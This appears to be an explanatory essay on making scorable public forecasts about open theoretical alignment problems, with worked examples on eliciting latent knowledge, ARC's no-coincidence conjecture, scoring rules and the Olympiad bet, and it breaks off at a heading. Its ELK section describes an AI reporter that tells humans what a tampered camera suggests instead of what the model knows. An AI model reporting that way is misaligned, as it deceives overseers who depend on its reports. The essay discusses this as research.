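# How to make checkable public forecasts of progress on open theoretical AI alignment problems

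## What a checkable forecast about a theoretical problem must contain

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what their designers intend. Much of the work is experimental, but some of the problems are theoretical, meaning that the answer would be a proof, a disproof, a definition, or a method justified by argument. Researchers and their funders often say how likely they think such an answer is and how soon it may come. Such a forecast is checkable if someone other than the forecaster can later determine, using rules fixed in advance, whether the event happened. These forecasts are harder to check than the probability forecasts of rain that meteorologists were already scoring in 1950, because people agree on what rain is, while alignment researchers often disagree about what would count as solving a theoretical problem.

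The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical alignment research, supplied a good specimen of the difficulty in December 2021. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out a problem they thought central to alignment: getting an AI model to report what it knows. They were optimistic about "significant progress" by the end of 2022, which could mean getting closer to a solution or coming to understand what makes the problem so difficult. The sentence has a date, which puts it ahead of most. It has no probability, though, and it is hard to describe a year of honest work that would make it false. A promising algorithm would count, and so might an argument against every algorithm. Here is a version that someone could score:

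> By 31 December 2022 someone will publish a training method for eliciting latent knowledge, and by 31 March 2023 no one, including the judges, will have produced a sound counterexample to it. The probability of this is 10%. The judges are three named researchers from outside ARC, who will decide by majority, using only public documents and the account of a counterexample in ARC's report. A counterexample that the majority considers borderline does not count against the method. This forecast was posted on 20 December 2021 on a public page that keeps its edit history.

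The 10% is invented, and an actual forecast would have to name the judges. Without the words "neither the judges", the forecast would come out true for any method that nobody was interested enough to attack. The rewriting also drops the half of the original about understanding why the problem is hard. That half needs its own question, perhaps whether ARC will publish a test case that ARC says defeats every algorithm it can think of.

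Most vague claims do not become usable forecasting questions, even after they are sharpened. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) call a question a "proto-question" if its general thrust is clear but its wording is too loose to settle. Their software agents wrote 14,073 proto-questions about current affairs and sharpened every one, but only 1,499, about one in nine, passed the filters for quality, ambiguity and duplication. These questions were about budgets, court cases and hurricanes, where official sources usually record the outcome.

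### The tampered camera

ARC illustrates the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. A search then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to a human. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and after one of them the diamond may be gone while the camera still shows it. In a simple version from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens, so the human sees a diamond and approves. But the predictor probably couldn't have predicted the video correctly unless its internal calculation represented the tampering somewhere. ELK is the problem of training the model to report the tampering rather than what a human watching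 the video would believe. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

The obvious approach is to attach a second output to the predictor, a "reporter", and train it on questions that humans can easily answer with certainty, but two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of events into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two agree on every correctly labelled training case, and if a labeller makes a mistake, the simulator fits the data better. When the photo is over the lens and the reporter is asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. Christiano and colleagues treat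 the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a counterexample. To win, the breaker must describe a case in which the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that it is wrong. Because ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, one such case is enough to reject a method, even if it is unlikely to arise in practice.

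### Conjectures, problems in words, research programmes

People attach probabilities to three sorts of object in this field, and the sort determines how much is left for a judge to decide.

A formal conjecture is a mathematical statement precise enough for a proof or a disproof to settle it. An example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. The judge of a forecast about a formal conjecture only has to check a proof. The forecaster still has to distinguish whether the statement is true from whether anyone will prove or refute it by a given date. Somebody can consistently put 95% on the truth of a conjecture and 5% on a proof this year. Only the forecast about the proof is certain to resolve, because the conjecture may never be proved or refuted.

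ELK is stated in words, but Christiano and colleagues do give conditions for success. The trained model must run in about the same time as the original and do about as well at the original task when nobody asks it anything. When somebody does ask, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Anyone can measure the running time and the performance, but Christiano and colleagues "don't pretend to have a formal definition" of "knows". They argue that research can go ahead without one, since every approach so far fails in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew, and the field will have made significant progress by the time the point becomes debatable. This seems a sensible way to do research, but it is awkward for a forecaster, because arguments about what the model really knew would start just when a method had become good enough for the forecast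 to need settling.

A research programme is a line of work by one group or author on several linked problems, with no single statement to prove. ARC's worst-case approach to alignment is a programme, and ELK is one problem inside it. Nothing settles a whole programme, so forecasts about one have to use a proxy, such as a paper, a prize, a later grant or the opinion of a panel. The ELK report contains two probabilities from Christiano that show how easily forecasts about a problem and a programme can be confused. He gave "perhaps" 50% that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and 25% that within a year there would be major progress that "qualitatively changes our picture". The first forecast is about the problem and has no date. A solution would settle it one way, but the report has no agreed standard of impossibility that would settle it the other way. The second is about the programme, and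 although it has a date, it predicts a change in how the researchers see their subject, which an outsider could hardly check without asking them.

### What fails when a part is missing

The rewritten ELK forecast has a claim, a date, a probability, a judge, a limit on the admissible evidence, a rule for doubtful cases and a dated record. The other parts need a definite claim to apply to. A forecast of success with no date can never be proved wrong, because the solution may always come later. A forecast with no probability can't be scored, because one reader may take "optimistic" to mean 55% and another 90%, and the forecaster can choose between them afterwards.

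The judge matters most for problems stated in words. If a forecast names no judge, whoever argues longest will decide whether it came true. Judging is hard even for the people who wrote the problem. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for ELK proposals and received 197. According to its *ELK prize results*, it gave 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, $274,000 in all. A proposal won a prize if ARC thought it overcame all the counterexamples listed so far. Even with this fairly clear criterion, ARC reported "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. For example, one family of proposals let the reporter choose which parts of the predictor to look at, with a penalty for looking at too many. ARC found it ambiguous whether these proposals qualified, because the counterexample that defeated them had the same structure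 as one already on the list but was technically different. ARC was applying its own criterion to its own problem within weeks. Outsiders who have to interpret somebody else's wording after several years will have a harder time.

A forecast needs rules on evidence because the evidence may be missing when the question is judged. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 of their finished questions by hand. Three had to be annulled because data was unavailable. A government shutdown had stopped one data collection, and in the other two cases the source named in the question did not publish the required figure. From this they estimate an annulment rate of about 4%, against roughly 8% historically on Metaculus, a large forecasting platform. They also found it hard to confirm that an obscure event had *not* happened, since an empty search result proves little. This difficulty is common in theoretical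 alignment, where "Nobody has found a counterexample" might mean that the method is sound, or that someone found a counterexample and told only a few colleagues. Limiting the evidence to documents public by a fixed day gives every judge the same material, although unpublished results will still be missed.

A forecast needs a rule for doubtful cases because one will eventually come up. ARC gives the example of a thief who quickly swaps a diamond for a fake, which is plainly robbery, and one who replaces its atoms with new carbon atoms over many years, which is less clear. A forecaster can decide in advance whether borderline cases count as yes, count as no, or void the question. Voiding often biases the results. If the disputed outcomes are near-successes, voiding them removes the partial successes and leaves the clear failures.

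A forecast needs a dated record that nobody can quietly edit. Without one, the forecaster may misremember a 40% forecast as 60%, or publish only the forecasts that came true.

### Two scores, and why honesty pays under both

Once a question is settled, a scoring rule computes a score from the stated probability and the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. He worried that forecasters announce whatever the scoring scheme rewards instead of what they expect.

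A short calculation shows why that does not work here. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is $q$ and reports $p$. The score the forecaster should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $q(1-q)$ does not depend on the report. The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, so only reporting the true belief gives the best expected score. With a belief of 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 60% gives 0.22 and reporting 100% gives 0.30. This result depends on the squaring. If the penalty were the plain distance between probability and outcome, the same forecaster would do best to exaggerate, because reporting 70% would give an expected penalty of 0.42 and reporting 100% would give 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when only the honest report has the best expected score, as with the Brier score.

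The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it does not, and lower is again better. The expected score is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $-q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is negative below $p=q$, zero there, and positive above, so the minimum is again at the honest report. The two rules treat confident mistakes differently. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 0.1% and another gave it 1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.980. Their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 4.6, and a forecast of 0% would have scored infinity. This difference matters for long-shot questions such as "solved by next year". Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently no matter how much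 data there is. The forecast should therefore state which scoring rule will be used.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities in a set of forecasts match how often the events happened. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by stated probability and found that it had rained only half the time after forecasts of 80% or more. Calibration is usually measured by sorting forecasts into bins, squaring the difference between each bin's average forecast and its observed frequency, and averaging the squares, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

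Forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who gives every open problem a 3% chance each year will be well calibrated if 3% of them are solved each year, but those forecasts won't help a funder choose which problem to back. The Brier score accounts for this because it equals the calibration error, minus a term for how well the forecasts separate the events that happened from those that did not, plus a term that depends only on the overall frequency of the events. Calibration is also hard to measure from a few forecasts. Ten perfectly calibrated 70% forecasts will produce anywhere from five to nine successes about 92% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster can look like someone whose 70% forecasts come true 50% or 90% of the time.

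### How many questions it takes

Take two forecasters on a question whose true chance is 70%. One says 70%, the other 60%. If the event happens, the 70% forecaster does better by $0.16-0.09=0.07$ Brier points. If it does not, the 60% forecaster does better by $0.49-0.36=0.13$. On average the better forecaster leads by

$$0.7\times 0.07-0.3\times 0.13=0.01$$

points a question. The luck on each question is far bigger than that. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derive the variance of the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores as $4q(1-q)(b-p)^2$, where $q$ is the true chance and $b$ and $p$ are the two forecasts. Here that is $4\times 0.21\times 0.01=0.0084$, a standard deviation of about 0.09. Over $n$ independent questions the standard error of the average lead is $0.09/\sqrt{n}$, and for the lead of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, $n$ has to be about 340.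 Even then the observed lead will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level, their formula gives about 520.

Nothing is wrong with the Brier score here. The same calculation with the logarithmic score comes to about 350 questions. What helps is a larger disagreement, because the number needed falls with the square of the gap:

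| Second forecaster says | Average lead of the 70% forecaster | Standard deviation per question | Questions for a two-standard-error lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 336 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.18 | 84 |
| 40% | 0.09 | 0.27 | 38 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.37 | 21 |

Simulations also show that a small set of questions often fails to separate forecasters by skill. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (Bosse, 2023) simulates a forecaster who always knows the true probability and others whose forecasts have random noise added. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill reached statistical significance less than half the time. With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with half as much noise did so about 24% of the time. Bosse argued that being consistently off by ten percentage points matters, in reply to a reader who suggested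 that a difference might not matter if 100 questions cannot reveal it. He is surely right in the case of a funder who has to choose between projects.

Small samples are sometimes enough to detect a difference in accuracy. Bosse's *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* compared the platforms on 64 questions that both had carried, though the questions were not chosen at random. The average Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, a significant difference. This gap of 0.023 is more than twice the one in the worked example, and detecting it takes about 64 questions if the spread per question is the same as in that example.

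Fewer than 64 questions in theoretical alignment are settled in a year. At five a year, settling 340 would take 68 years. If the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 60% still has a 47% chance of being ahead of one who says 70% after five questions, and a 35% chance after ten. Low probabilities require even more questions, and many forecasts that a hard problem will be solved soon deserve low probabilities. Distinguishing a correct 5% from a mistaken 2% takes about 840 questions with the Brier score.

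All these figures also assume that the questions are independent. That assumption is fair for a mixture of elections, interest rates and football, but poor for five questions about a single research programme, where one good idea or one researcher leaving can decide them all. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.5, five questions provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and twenty provide about as much as 1.9.

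A short record of forecasts can still expose gross error. If someone gives 90% to each of five independent events and none of them happens, either the forecaster is badly wrong or a one-in-100,000 event has occurred. A short record can also settle sharp disagreements. If one person says 90% and another says 10%, a single outcome favours one of them by nine to one. If they say 70% and 60%, a success favours the higher forecast by only seven to six. So it makes sense for people in this field to answer the same questions, and to pick those they disagree on most.

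It also makes sense to spend more effort on the wording than on the second digit of the probability. If unclear wording leads a judge to wrongly resolve one question in five as a no, the average Brier score of a forecaster who gave each question 70% worsens by 0.08. That is eight times the expected effect of being ten percentage points off on all five.

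## The no-coincidence conjecture, which a proof could settle

Forecasts about mathematical statements should have the fewest problems with wording, but theoretical alignment has few such statements. One is the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which researchers at ARC formulated in 2023 and Eric Neyman published for them in February 2025. It grew out of a principle that the mathematician Timothy Gowers stated informally, that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians believe that the ten digits are equally common in π, though nobody has proved it. If 3 turned out to make up 11% of the digits, there should be an explanation that makes the extra 3s unsurprising, even if it isn't a proof.

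ARC cares about this because it wants to use a trained neural network's internal structure to explain why the network does far better on its training data than one with random weights would. Its belief that such explanations exist comes from Gowers's principle. Only some researchers share this intuition, and it is hard to argue about whether such an informal claim is true, so ARC tried to state it mathematically.

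### The statement

The conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* is about reversible circuits, which turn a string of $3n$ bits into another string of $3n$ bits using only gates that can be run backwards. Different inputs therefore always give different outputs. A circuit $C$ has the property $P(C)$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. According to the conjecture, there is an algorithm $V$, the verifier, that receives a circuit and a string of bits $\pi$, called the advice, and meets two conditions:

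- For every circuit with the property, some advice makes $V$ accept, and the length of that advice is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes $V$ accept.

$V$ must also run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input.

To see why $P(C)$ would be a coincidence in a random circuit, suppose that the circuit shuffles the $2^{3n}$ possible strings like a pack of cards. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each of them has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that does too. On average there will be about $2^n$ such hits. The chance of no hits is roughly

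$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

With $n=20$, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and about a million of them should be hits. The chance that a random circuit has none is about $e^{-1{,}048{,}576}$, a decimal point followed by some 455,000 zeros. In ARC's example, a random circuit has $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, and each gate applies one of the $8!=40{,}320$ reversible functions on three bits to three randomly assigned wires. For $n=20$ there are fewer than $e^{161{,}000}$ such circuits, so luck alone should not produce even one with no hits.

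Some circuits do have the property, though. One of them flips every bit, so an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. This isn't luck, because the reason is obvious from the circuit. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure responsible for it, and that a fairly short string can point out that structure. ARC also conjectured that random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) cites a theorem by Gay and colleagues that the outputs of such circuits are nearly independent, which makes the property rare.

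The 99% allows $V$ some errors, and the conjecture would be much less plausible without that allowance. One hit is enough to show that a circuit lacks the property, but showing that a circuit has it seems to require ruling out every input. ARC proves that this is as hard as any problem of its kind. Given any circuit $D$ that reads $n$ bits and outputs one bit, we can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of $n$ bits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and flips every bit of $z$ when $D(x)=0$ but changes nothing when $D(x)=1$. If $z$ starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros exactly when $D(x)=1$, so the new circuit has the property exactly when $D$ never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote has "satisfiable" where it should have "unsatisfiable".) If $V$ never accepted a circuit without the property, there would therefore be a short proof for every $D$ that never outputs 1. That would mean NP = coNP, which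 most complexity theorists think is false.

The conjecture allows $V$ to wrongly accept some circuits, as long as they are rare. For example, a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any visible pattern has about a 37% chance of having the property. $V$ must accept every circuit that has the property, so ARC expects it to accept this one based on the unchanged bits, which will often be a mistake.

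### How ARC arrived at the wording

ARC first considered circuits that output a single bit, and the property of always outputting 1. But in some of the most natural distributions, most random circuits compute a constant, so always outputting 1 is unsurprising. Even with a better distribution, $V$ could ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs, and accept if it saw only 1s. ARC then tried circuits from $2n$ bits to $n$ bits, and the property of never outputting all zeros. Sampling doesn't help $V$ here, because an all-zero output may be too rare to find. But ordinary random circuits still don't behave like random functions, so ARC switched to reversible circuits, which seem to.

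ARC also thinks a stronger version is probably true, in which the advice is hardly longer than the description of the circuit. ARC would revise the published wording if somebody found a clever sampling verifier. That wording is also weaker than what ARC means, since $V$ might work with advice that doesn't describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense.

Small details of the statement can make the conjecture trivially true or false. If every gate were a Toffoli gate, which flips one bit when two others are both 1, an input of all zeros would produce an output of all zeros. No circuit would then have the property, and a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy both conditions. ARC avoids this by allowing all 40,320 gates. But its statement is false if read literally, as covering every $n$. When $n=1$, ARC's random circuit is a single gate, which has the property if it sends the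 four strings ending in 0 to the four strings ending in 1. This is true of $4!\times 4!=576$ of the 40,320 gates, or 1.4%. $V$ must accept all of these, but it may accept at most 1% of circuits. ARC obviously meant large $n$, and a few extra words fix the statement, but a carelessly worded forecast question could have resolved on this error.

### Where the conjecture stands

Nobody appears to have published a proof or a disproof by early December 2026. There are two amended versions.

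*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* applies the 99% only to circuits that lack the property, and then shows how one might raise it. A circuit is a false alarm if it lacks the property but some advice makes $V$ accept it. Any circuit can be efficiently translated into a second circuit that lacks the property exactly when the original is a false alarm. Running $V$ on the translation therefore gives a second test. A circuit with the property passes both tests, while a false alarm passes both only if its translation is a false alarm too. If each round catches at least a tenth of the remaining false alarms, 22 rounds reduce them from 1% to 0.1%. That catch rate is an unproved assumption, and in the discussion ARC's side saw no reason it should hold. ARC's side also found the stronger conjecture plausible, so deriving it from the original wouldn't have reduced their confidence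 in the original much. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

Dunbar and Aaronson's version is about neural networks. They faced the same problem that ARC had met in ordinary circuits, since some random networks give nearly the same output for every input. They found that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the function each neuron applies is nonlinear and averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. The common function tanh meets this condition, but ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not. They conjecture that a verifier exists for tanh networks with $n$ inputs, each equal to $\pm1$, and $n$ outputs, where the rare property is that no input makes every output negative.

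As printed, this version seems to be false for a trivial reason. There are $2^n$ inputs, and each makes all $n$ outputs negative with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of such inputs is one, not $2^n$. If the outputs behave independently, about 37% of random networks have no such input. The verifier would have to accept all of these and still reject 99% of networks, which is impossible. Aaronson's October 2025 talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, describes networks with $2n$ input bits and $n$ outputs, which brings the expected number back to $2^n$. The repair is therefore easy, but a forecaster would need to specify which version they mean by "the neural network no-coincidence conjecture".

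Dunbar and Aaronson call themselves agnostic about their conjecture. In the talk, Aaronson is more sceptical, and suspects that a network with such a rare property would usually have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". But obfuscation alone would not refute ARC's conjecture. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore ways to disguise a circuit by making many small, random, local changes, each of which preserves its function. If someone disguised the bit-flipping circuit this way, the advice could list the changes in reverse, and $V$ could undo them one at a time to recover the original. The conjecture requires only that such advice exist, even if nobody can find it. To refute it, a sceptic would need circuits that have the property but were not produced by such a series of changes.

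The conjecture will be hard to prove or disprove outright. According to the post on amplification, a disproof would show that NP ≠ coNP, because if the two were equal, there would be a verifier that is never wrong. NP ≠ coNP implies P ≠ NP, so a disproof would also settle the most famous question in theoretical computer science. A proof may not exist. The Alignment Research Center thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because it expects that nobody can rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. It does think someone could realistically find a particular verifier that probably works. A forecaster should therefore most expect a conditional result, such as a disproof that assumes an accepted conjecture about cryptography.

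### A question about the conjecture

Here is a forecast with those outcomes written in, again with invented probabilities and unnamed judges.

> This question concerns the computational no-coincidence conjecture as ARC's website stated it on 1 January 2027. Random circuits follow the distribution in its third footnote, and the 99% condition applies to all sufficiently large $n$. The question closes on 31 December 2028. The answer is "proved" or "disproved" if by then someone has published a correct proof or disproof from the standard axioms. It is "conditional" if the only correct proof or disproof also assumes one or more of these: that NP ≠ coNP; that one-way functions exist; that secure indistinguishability obfuscation exists; that random reversible circuits of this depth are pseudorandom permutations. The answer is "open" in every other case, even if someone has proved that the standard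 axioms cannot decide the matter. A result that exploits a detail of the wording counts, but a result about a repaired statement does not, whoever made the repair. If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the three judges decide only whether the Lean statement means the same as this one. They must assess any other proof themselves, with whatever expert help they want. A proof counts only if it has convinced a majority of the judges by 30 June 2029. The forecast is 1% proved, 2% disproved, 17% conditional and 80% open. If there is a disproof, conditional or not, the forecast gives a 30% chance that the judges find that it exploits a detail of the wording and does not apply to some replacement statement that ARC would accept. It also gives a 75% chance that ARC says publicly, within six months of the disproof, that it still expects surprising behaviour in neural networks to have an explanation.

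The list of allowed assumptions has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise someone could assume a restatement of the conjecture and "prove" it in a line. A forecaster who expects an unlisted assumption to matter, perhaps one about random circuits that nobody has stated yet, should assign the probability of a result that depends on it to "open".

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Judges would have very little of the argument left to check, but they would still have to compare the Lean statement with the English one. If the statement omitted the words "sufficiently large", Lean would accept the calculation for $n=1$ as a disproof. Question writers could try translating the statement into Lean before the question opens, since that would probably expose this kind of error.

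The four probabilities also constrain each other and the forecaster's other beliefs. For example, anyone who gives 2% to "disproved" must give at least 2% to a proof of P ≠ NP by the same date. On Brier's original scale, summed over all four outcomes, the forecast scores 0.07 if the answer is "open" and 1.33 if it is "conditional".

### When the statement falls and the idea stands

The main objection to forecasting a formal conjecture is that it may be the wrong thing to forecast. Funders want to know whether neural networks have explanations that someone could use. This conjecture is about reversible circuits, which stand in for networks, and it could be false for reasons that have nothing to do with networks. ARC made the same reservation when it published the conjecture. It said a disproof might make it lose faith that networks are explainable and change research direction, but added in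 a footnote that this assumed it had not "messed up the conjecture statement".

This happened to a different ARC conjecture on 4 December 2026. ARC works on predicting the average output of a computation from its structure, without running it on random samples. It calls such predictions mechanistic but has never formally defined the word. Its central hope, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a stronger, fully formal conjecture, which required a method to beat sampling by a definite margin. The squared error of sampling after $k$ samples is proportional to $1/k$, so its sum over $k$ grows without limit, as $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ does. The conjectured method would keep the corresponding sum finite.

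An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, and the team verified it in Lean. It disproves a version of the conjecture that counts how often a method consults the computation, not how long the method runs. The main conjecture is "very likely false", but disproving it may require an assumption about computational hardness. Hilton and colleagues are confident that the counterexample is a fundamental obstacle, not a loophole. They also say that it does not affect the matching sampling principle and is only a small negative update on their agenda.

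Questions like the ones above would have had different answers after this one event. The version about consulting the computation was disproved, but the main conjecture was still open, or conditional at best. The disproof did not rely on a minor detail, and ARC kept the idea. Anyone who had asked only "Will ARC's conjecture be disproved in 2026?" would now be arguing about which of these they meant. The judges would also have had little to read, because ARC thought the line of work was mostly closed and published an AI-generated summary of the counterexample instead of a proper write-up.

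So a forecast can name both the statement and the idea, and it should. The weakness is that ARC supplies the evidence about the idea. Hilton and colleagues may well be right that the update is small, but a research group could say that after any setback. One remedy is to ask for two more probabilities in advance. Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident in the idea, and thinks the formal statement has a 90% chance of being true if the idea is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. A disproof should then cut confidence in the idea to

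$$\frac{0.7\times 0.1}{0.7\times 0.1+0.3\times 0.7}=25\%.$$

If the 90% had been 40%, the result would be 67%, which one could fairly call a small update. Recording the numbers beforehand prevents anyone from choosing between these results after the event.

ARC has partly done this for the no-coincidence conjecture, writing that an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than to make it false. The first set of numbers fits that remark, with a 9% chance that the statement is true although the idea is wrong and a 7% chance of the reverse. The second set, with chances of 9% and 42%, does not. A forecaster who agrees with ARC and starts from the same 70% and 30% would have to drop below 30% confidence in the idea after a disproof. ARC therefore has less room to dismiss a disproof of this conjecture than if it had said nothing.

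The forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* described belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) belief in its overall agenda, although nobody there had worked on it directly for a while. By June 2026 the agenda had moved on to mechanistic estimates, but it still included the informal principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, says that ARC needs, among other things, a way to find the structure behind surprising behaviour and use it in an estimate. The same account admits that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Such failure could discredit the informal principle while the formal conjecture stays open for decades. A forecaster who cares about the principle should therefore add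 a question that can be resolved without a proof, perhaps whether ARC will publish, by the end of 2028, one non-trivial case that it says it fully understands.

Formal statements may also be settled sooner than their history suggests. ARC's staff and visitors had spent about a person-year on the conjecture that was settled in December. Hilton and colleagues call that effort a strategic mistake even given what they knew beforehand, because AI systems would predictably have a good chance of solving such a formal problem soon.

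## Forecasts about open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has the best record of how long precisely stated problems stay open. Forecasters can use it to estimate a base rate, which here means how often open problems have been solved in the past. That rate was very low and fairly steady until 2026, when AI systems solved hundreds of open problems within a few months.

### A conjecture's chances in an ordinary year

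In 2014 AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence about the future of AI, listed the conjectures it could find on Wikipedia, with the dates when people posed and settled them. The group updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* includes the conjectures that are still open, because leaving them out would make mathematicians seem to settle conjectures faster than they do. It uses a method that medical researchers apply to patients who are still alive when a study ends. A conjecture still open after 60 years counts as having survived 60 years and then drops out of the calculation. The share still open falls exponentially with age, with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100.

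A half-life of 117 years means that a conjecture open on 1 January has a chance of

$$1-2^{-1/117}=0.59\%$$

of being settled during the year. Suppose somebody had asked in January 2020 whether anyone would settle Goldbach's conjecture by the end of 2029. The starting estimate would have been $1-2^{-10/117}=5.8\%$. Goldbach's conjecture dates from 1742, but on an exponential curve age makes no difference. A funder who backed work on twenty conjectures for five years should have expected 0.6 solutions, with a 45% chance of at least one if the outcomes were independent.

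The rounding hardly matters, since a half-life of 100 years gives 0.69% a year. The choice of conjectures matters more. The list may leave out old unsolved conjectures that people have forgotten, which would make the estimated rate of solution too high. It may also include too many hard problems, since some conjectures may be famous because they are hard, and that would make the estimate too low. The last hundred years of the curve are based on few data points.

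Experts' dates have not been obviously better. William Gasarch, a computer scientist, has polled researchers three times on P versus NP, the question whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In the first poll (Gasarch 2002), 79 of the 100 respondents predicted when someone would settle the question. Five said by 2009 and another twelve said in the 2010s, and all seventeen were wrong. If we treat their share, 22%, as the group's probability of an answer by 2019, the Brier score is 0.046. The 117-year half-life gives 10% for the same period, for a better score of 0.010. One question is weak evidence, and Gasarch asked for dates, not probabilities.

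The polls are better known for the share of respondents who believed that P ≠ NP. *Guess Which Way?* (Lipton, 2024) gives this share as 61% in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, with 99% among experts in 2019. *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now!* (Gasarch, 2019) reports 152 respondents in 2012 and 124 in 2019, but puts the 2019 share "at about 80%". Whichever figure is right, it is a share of people, not a probability. It would be the same whether those respondents were certain that P ≠ NP or thought it only slightly more likely than not.

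### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, made a forecast that did resolve, though it was about a competition instead of an open problem. The competition, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), gives secondary-school students six hard problems over two days. They argued about AI progress in November 2021, and Christiano published the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022.

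Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast whether, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) could win a gold medal at it under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing challenge for AI systems. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave a probability below 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He defined this as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

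Yudkowsky and Christiano staked only "epistemic credit", not money. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if the AI won gold, because $\log_2(16/8)=1$. Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if it did not, because $\log_2(92/84)=0.13$. These gains are the differences between their base-2 logarithmic scores. An observer who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, and Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky otherwise. Christiano soon conceded that this was too mechanical, because neither of them had thought about the question for long.

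He also wrote down what a gold medal would teach him. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. This commits him to something he didn't mention. If gold has an 8% chance and would raise the estimate to 40%, then the absence of gold must lower it to

$$\frac{0.25-0.08\times 0.40}{0.92}=23.7\%.$$

AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold standard in July 2025. Christiano confirmed the result, so his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.85 and Yudkowsky's gets 0.71. Neither did as well as the crowd on Manifold, a play-money prediction market whose prices can be read as probabilities. Soon after the market on the bet opened, one trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40%. A forecast of 40% would have scored 0.36. The same trader complained that the money would be locked up for years. Prices on distant questions may therefore be unreliable,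 because people who think a price is wrong may not bother to correct it.

### "By the end of 2025" or "before the 2025 Olympiad"

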